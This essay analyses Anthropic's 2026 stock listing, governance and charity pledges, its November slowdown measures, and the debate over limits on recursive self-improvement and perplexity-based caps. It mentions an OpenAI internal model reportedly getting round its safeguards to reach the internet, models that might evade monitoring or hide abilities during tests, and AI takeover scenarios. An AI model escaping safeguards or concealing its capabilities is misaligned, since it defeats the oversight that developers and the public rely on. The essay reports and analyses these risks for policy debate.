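This gives directors some legal protection. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, Gadinis says, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to turn down money for the sake of safety.

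They have little obligation to do so. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so an outsider who thinks the board is neglecting humanity can't sue over it. Nobody has much experience of how this works under pressure, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all far smaller.

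Public shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to put profit first either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Issuing more stock can't dilute it, and it expires only if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. Outside investors would therefore gain real power if the founders fell out. That possibility matters because the founders left their last company partly over personal conflicts.

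### What the Trust can do

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to counter the pull of stockholders' interests. The five trustees vote with one share that pays them nothing and that they can't sell. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the company chose its seven directors before the listing, and Ortutay describes the new arrangement:

| Who chooses the directors | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
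|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| Shareholders, including the founders | 3 | 3 |
| The Trust, with a board committee's consent | 0 | 1 |

The filing says that the Trust elects a majority, but that majority includes the last seat, which the Trust can fill only with a committee's agreement. The founders will probably control that committee, so the Trust can no longer install a majority they oppose. The founders can't fill the seat without the Trust either. The change may be smaller in practice than it looks, since one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in October and the chief executive could break ties.

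The Trust also can't manage the company. Gadinis points out that trustees who dislike a decision would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees receive a class of stock that votes only on certain matters, presumably including this one. If so, the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trustees, which gives employees some power too.

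Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke presumably knows a good deal about resisting panicky markets, but all four would need expert advice to judge whether a model was safe to train.

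### Pressure from investors

Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares or decline to buy new ones. That matters because Anthropic's plans are expensive. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand in October and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and that it will need still more computing power. Anthropic was already bringing in more cash than it spent, but meeting those commitments will require fast-growing revenue, new investment or both.

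Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting recursive self-improvement (RSI) at the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Shareholders therefore have a strong financial reason to want RSI, which Amodei has urged developers to be wary of. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Investors would probably have paid less for a company that promised to make expensive sacrifices to reduce risk.

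Amodei was more forthright on the day of the listing. He said in a Times Square speech that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Being a public company can also make Anthropic more open. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out much more information, and thinks this could matter as much as the company's special corporate structure. His view gets a little support from November, when Anthropic acknowledged in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

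Some investors also want more caution. In the week of 12 October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees public pension money, wrote to Amodei asking him to pause the listing. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first. 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says he asked the company to respond fully and transparently to concerns it had raised itself. Anthropic contacted him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), and went public about five weeks later.

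Levine had a good point, since a company that warns investors about human extinction should expect them to ask what it plans to do about the risk. But the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, so he had very little leverage.

### Keeping a safety culture

Growth may have changed Anthropic as much as money has. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The AI safety community supplied most of the early staff but is far too small to fill a company of more than 5,000 people. The culture has very likely weakened somewhat, though five people's accounts can't show by how much.

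The *Post*, which interviewed more than a dozen people, describes a culture that still seems very strong. Amodei leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Even recruits for back-office jobs had to pass a culture interview, which one hiring manager described in a text message as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Both accounts could be true, since a large company might become less expert in AI risk and less worried about it while still believing in its mission and its leader.

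An employee who left this year told the *Post* that people at Anthropic feel that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". That reasoning is close to what Zarkesh describes, and it would let the company become very rich without anyone there feeling corrupted.

The *Post* also found evidence against the most cynical view, that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to impress investors. In an internal memo in 2022, before the company had released a product, Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%, so he evidently believed in the danger before he could profit much from it. About two months before the listing, he said on television that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", the remark Soares complained about. The listing may have led him to soften his language, but four years of research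 may also have made him more hopeful.

### Fortunes promised to charity

All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They seem to have cared about charity long before they had much to give. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which causes could do the most good.

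Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That gives them nearly 10% of the company together, and at a valuation of $1 trillion their pledges would be worth roughly $80 billion. In March, Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, which was nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith used to work there.

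Employees have also pledged equity. For much of its history, Anthropic let new staff promise up to half of theirs to non-profits and added three shares for every one they gave. Anthropic estimates that earlier pledges and its new public benefit fund would together commit about 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

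These promises weaken the motive of greed, although each founder would keep nearly $3 billion. Donors still have an incentive to make Anthropic more valuable, because a higher share price means more money for the causes they care about. Someone who would never compromise on safety for personal gain might be tempted to do it to pay for malaria vaccines.

Anthropic's own gift, the public benefit fund, was one of the nine costly choices that Amodei listed in October. The company put 846.8 million non-voting shares into it, about 5% of the total. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's disruption of workers' jobs as an example of a problem it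 could address. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It makes political donations separately, and had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

Anthropic owns the fund outright. It says it chose this over a conventional charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. As of 21 October, according to EconoTimes, it hadn't said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money. The fund could do a great deal of good, but calling it a sacrifice is premature until it gives money away. Safety organisations seeking a grant would be asking a company they might need to criticise.

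### Whether donations buy silence

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety says some safety groups privately backed the MisAnthropic Statement but feared that signing would harm their relationships or funding. He named none of them, so nobody can check how many there were or whether they had other reasons for not signing. He also has some interest in saying this, because silent supporters make the campaign he organised look more popular.

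Still, such a fear would be understandable. Karnofsky, quoted in Transformer, noted that many Anthropic employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might review the company. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Money can influence these organisations without anyone making threats. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that wealth from AI companies is flowing back to the organisations that oversee them, and that these organisations may find it hard to notice if donors' interests have shaped their idea of useful work.

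Organisations have handled this conflict of interest differently. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter than that in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the research group FAR AI had no published policies on donations from those companies' employees. They would do well to publish some now that so much more money is available.

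Holly Elmore has made a more specific accusation than Hendrycks, saying that Coefficient Giving won't fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient's biggest donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and a funder could turn her down because it thinks her campaign won't work. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported her accusation and disclosed the funding.

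Transformer wrote that PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to receive much Anthropic money anyway. Such groups lose little by attacking the company, while a group doing evaluations or alignment research that Anthropic's staff admire could lose a lot. If groups that could lose funding keep quiet, the community will look more divided in public between loyalists and implacable opponents than it is. They may also keep quiet because they agree with Anthropic, since many of their staff share its view of AI and would do so without a donation.

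### What critics stand to gain

Critics have incentives of their own. People at OpenAI benefit if recruits and customers think Anthropic is careless. Campaign groups need supporters, and a frightening accusation against a famous company probably attracts more of them than measured approval. Independent writers gain readers from quarrels.

But some critics acted against their interests. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity shortly before the listing. Thomas Wolf's signature on the Statement could have ended Hugging Face's chance of becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators.

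A critic with an obvious stake can still be right. Noam Brown of OpenAI was criticising a competitor when he attacked Anthropic's tests, but METR, which sells no competing product, had similar complaints. Anthropic had an equally obvious stake in finding its own models safe enough, and METR agreed with that conclusion too.

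## Whether the November slowdown answers the critics

Throughout the autumn, critics asked what Anthropic would give up for the slowdown it was recommending to everyone else. Amodei responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The essay outlines a federal law and lists steps that Anthropic had already taken or was about to take on its own. In September, Amodei had written that the aim of such steps was for developers to improve their models more slowly and "make wise use of the time we gain".

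### What stopped and what carried on

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it hasn't started training. Its pause in releases affects other models and lasts until Anthropic thinks their protections are good enough. Some headlines merged these measures into one pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks.

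| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, from November to January at the earliest | Research on better training methods; sales of current Claude models |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models; work on the new ones |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Limited use, testing, and work on monitoring and controls |
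| 14-day wait, as a trial | Use of a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with that model; capabilities research with older ones |
| Staff moves | Capabilities work by more than 100 further employees | Capabilities work by the colleagues they leave behind |

Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve its models' alignment and the security around their weights. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Customers will notice little for now, since the current models stay available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

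The release pause has a narrower cause. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block attempts to use a model for harm, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Better classifiers would stop some criminals but wouldn't do much about a model with bad goals of its own. The delay to internal deployment addresses that danger more directly, because a company's staff can give a model access to code and computers that customers can't.

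The 14-day wait is the only measure aimed directly at recursive self-improvement (RSI). It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Parekh also notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic hasn't promised to keep them.

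In recent months Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Nolan reports that the further 100 or more employees include several senior leaders. Anthropic also restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of which its models had found.

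The pretraining delay looks rather like the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, a promise it dropped in February. Weak security could also have triggered that pause. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it would still pause when it saw good reason to. But the old policy set out what Anthropic had to put in place before resuming training, whereas this delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied.

### Five principles for a law

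The federal law Amodei outlines would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
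3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders the kind of access that METR now has at Anthropic.
4. **A speed limit on RSI.** Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reach certain levels of capability can't go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

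The second principle goes well beyond the draft bill that leaked in October, which let evaluators certify themselves and left the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge. Amodei now wants licensed testers and a government that can stop a company from training a model, subject to "a well-defined administrative process". It is still an open question how much evidence officials would need, which was a large part of the argument in October.

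Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, supports the first three principles. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he expects officials and companies to argue over blocking decisions under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still thinks the government should have the power to block, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh public safety against their own plans.

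### How a waiting period could work

In his fourth principle, Amodei tries to draw a line through a wide range of activities. For years, Anthropic has used AI for mundane jobs such as making its chips' calculations more efficient and writing code to filter data. At the other extreme is full RSI, with no human involvement. Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow it. During the waiting period, a company couldn't use its new model to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

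Much would depend on how the law defined a significant improvement, because a company might improve its model in many small steps and say that none was significant. If the law compared each version only with the one before, five gains of 5% could all avoid the wait, although together they would amount to 28%.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from 11 November, sensibly addresses this by comparing each version with the last model to have completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until it ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

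Under this proposal, developers could keep training a version's weights while they waited. Forbidding that would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also let better training methods accumulate, which developers could then apply all at once when the wait ended. Methods could accumulate in the same way during Anthropic's pretraining delay, since its researchers can still look for better ones.

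A company would also have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is often difficult. A tool that helps engineers see why a model fails may help them make it both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could review projects that are hard to classify, but the 14-day trial will be more informative if Anthropic publishes how it decided such cases.

### Two ways to pace the frontier

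Amodei discusses two ways to carry out the fifth principle. A government could cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or block models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because it gives companies a reason to invent better safeguards. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted if Congress gave it the power.

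Lifland prefers the cap. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard that is, even with good access. An agency applying Amodei's rule would have to make similar judgements about every frontier developer, and a lawsuit would probably follow.

Caps have their own problem, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Greenblatt's doubts about how much time a cut in computing power would gain apply here too. Amodei's method offers better incentives but depends on a measurement that nobody can yet make well. A government might therefore do better to start with a cap and add safety conditions as the science improves.

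### How far AI advances during a wait

METR estimated in November that the task horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a wait of t months, which is about 1.09 for a wait of 14 days.

| Length of wait | Growth in task horizons | A 20-hour horizon would become |
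|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 22 hours |
| Six weeks | 30% | 26 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 29 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | 35 hours |

These figures describe how much AI would improve during each period if the trend continued, not how much of that improvement a delay would prevent. A delay would prevent all of it only if every kind of progress stopped, but Anthropic's measures leave most of its research running, and its rivals haven't agreed to wait.

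Lifland's group estimates a much smaller effect, using a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In this model, the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Three days of growth at METR's rate is about 2%, compared with the 30% in the table.

The 14-day wait does better because it would apply again to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

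*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives similar results for superintelligence, estimating a delay of 37 days from the 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day one. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock made these estimates with a model from Lifland's group, so their agreement with him isn't independent confirmation. The estimates are also very uncertain.

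Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". By these estimates, his proposed wait would gain about a third of a year and Anthropic's trial about a tenth. He describes the trial as a first small step, so it would be unfair to expect it to gain that much alone. But the law he proposes would also need a much longer wait, or a strict version of the fifth principle, to come close to what he said was needed.

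China makes this harder. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down by a year or two, it would use up its whole lead. He is determined to keep that lead, so he needs China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back. Lifland complains that the essay says little about international coordination while implying that the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China.

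### What the critics made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of the policy but little of the philosophy. He still thinks Anthropic's best practices are so weak that spreading them doesn't justify racing towards superintelligence.

Mowshowitz is much friendlier to Amodei on the law. He backs him on state laws and liability, and agrees that America has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He also supports the three bills Amodei recommends for that purpose, from what he knows of them.

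The essay offered less to people who want RSI banned. The protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November had asked for a prohibition, and Amodei offered a delay. Even a strict 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, though training also takes time. The proposed agency could make the wait much longer, which might eventually bring the two positions closer.

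The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the November slowdown. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking over, in which case six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days.

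Häggström says that six generations may be a gross overestimate, and he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock drop that assumption and get a delay of 37 days. Häggström, one of the harshest critics of the 14-day wait, therefore credited it with more than twice as much delay as they did.

He is angriest that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts only 14 for Anthropic. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. This is persuasive if Anthropic's own model would cause the disaster, but less so if a rival would build something equally dangerous a few weeks later.

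Lifland takes a position between these two. He called the essay a step in the right direction and thinks the 14-day trial is useful practice for a longer wait. But he wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

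Zarkesh welcomed the delay and the staff moves, but they don't meet the letter's main request, because Anthropic controls the delay by itself and so doesn't have to trust anyone else.

### Gesture or sacrifice

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anyone who thinks the delay was a public relations exercise can point out that investors don't usually bid up a company's shares when it harms its own business.

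But one day's share price is weak evidence about the cost. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which some experts thought overblown, may also have raised the price. Investors may even have liked the delay because it made an expensive disaster or a government ban less likely. A precaution that benefits shareholders can also benefit the public, but it is harder to call a sacrifice.

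Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, as one critic of its strategy estimates, it could even lose first place, which would be a real sacrifice. But the lead would shrink by the full six weeks only if all the company's research stopped, and most of it continued. If Lifland is right that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it may also have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. The continuing research reduces both Anthropic's sacrifice and the delay's benefit to everyone else.

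The release pause probably costs Anthropic more revenue than the 14-day wait, since Anthropic earns nothing from a finished model it won't sell. The pause should also reduce misuse, but it does little to slow recursive self-improvement because Anthropic can still use the model in its own research. The 14-day wait does more to slow it.

Moving the staff may matter more than any of the delays. The more than 100 people moved are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but they come from a much smaller group whose skills every frontier company wants. Anthropic hasn't said how many people remain on capabilities work, which makes it harder to judge how large a sacrifice this is. METR had hoped to examine how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment.

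I think the slowdown is more than a gesture, but it would be an overstatement to say that Anthropic has started to pace the frontier by itself. Anthropic gave up some revenue and probably a little of its lead, and gained time to fix real weaknesses in its security. The delay to AI progress is small on every estimate above. Whether the time was well spent will depend largely on what Anthropic has improved by January, and the embedded evaluators are well placed to report on that.

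OpenAI has slowed down too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei says Anthropic slowed down before having an incident. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, which they could reduce by slowing down together.

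### Perplexity as a shared limit

To slow down together, companies need to agree on what they are limiting. Later on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. Downes (2026), who writes about technology and learning, quotes its two principles under the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

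OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also proposed something measurable, though that reaction to the word "evolving" is natural. He suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose a model always gives the actual next word in a passage a probability of one in eight. Its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

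Pachocki suggested that companies each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thanked the company and called perplexity a good candidate for one of the measurements. He quoted a METR employee who wasn't sure it was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

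Anthropic soon caught up, publishing its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure everything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and it can become far more capable without getting any better at predicting text. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which are older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would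 have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A developer could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining, though meant to make AI safer, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

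These are good objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the objections suggest. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also thinks these could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

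Kaplan's examples show why several limits could work better than one. A rule against models scoring above 140 would have caught o1 and o3 but missed GPT-4.5, while a limit set at GPT-4.5's loss would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed o3. A rule covering models that passed either limit would have caught all three. It would also be harder to cheat, because a developer that made its model's loss look worse would still have to hide what the finished model could do.

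The other measures have weaknesses too. METR found that capability scores rely on increasingly saturated benchmarks. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Even loss allows a fair comparison only if every company tests its models on the same text and no model has trained on it. An outside evaluator with access to several companies' models could run that test more credibly than any of the companies.

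Each company also has a reason to prefer the measure on which it has more room to grow. Zarkesh accepted that OpenAI might benefit from a limit based on perplexity, and Anthropic might benefit from arguing against one. Kaplan's objections could be both correct and convenient, so it helps that he published Anthropic's figures with them.

Parekh recalls that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. Supporting a slowdown in principle required very little of them. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further by sharing information with each other that companies usually guard, but they had not agreed on a limit that would make either of them stop.
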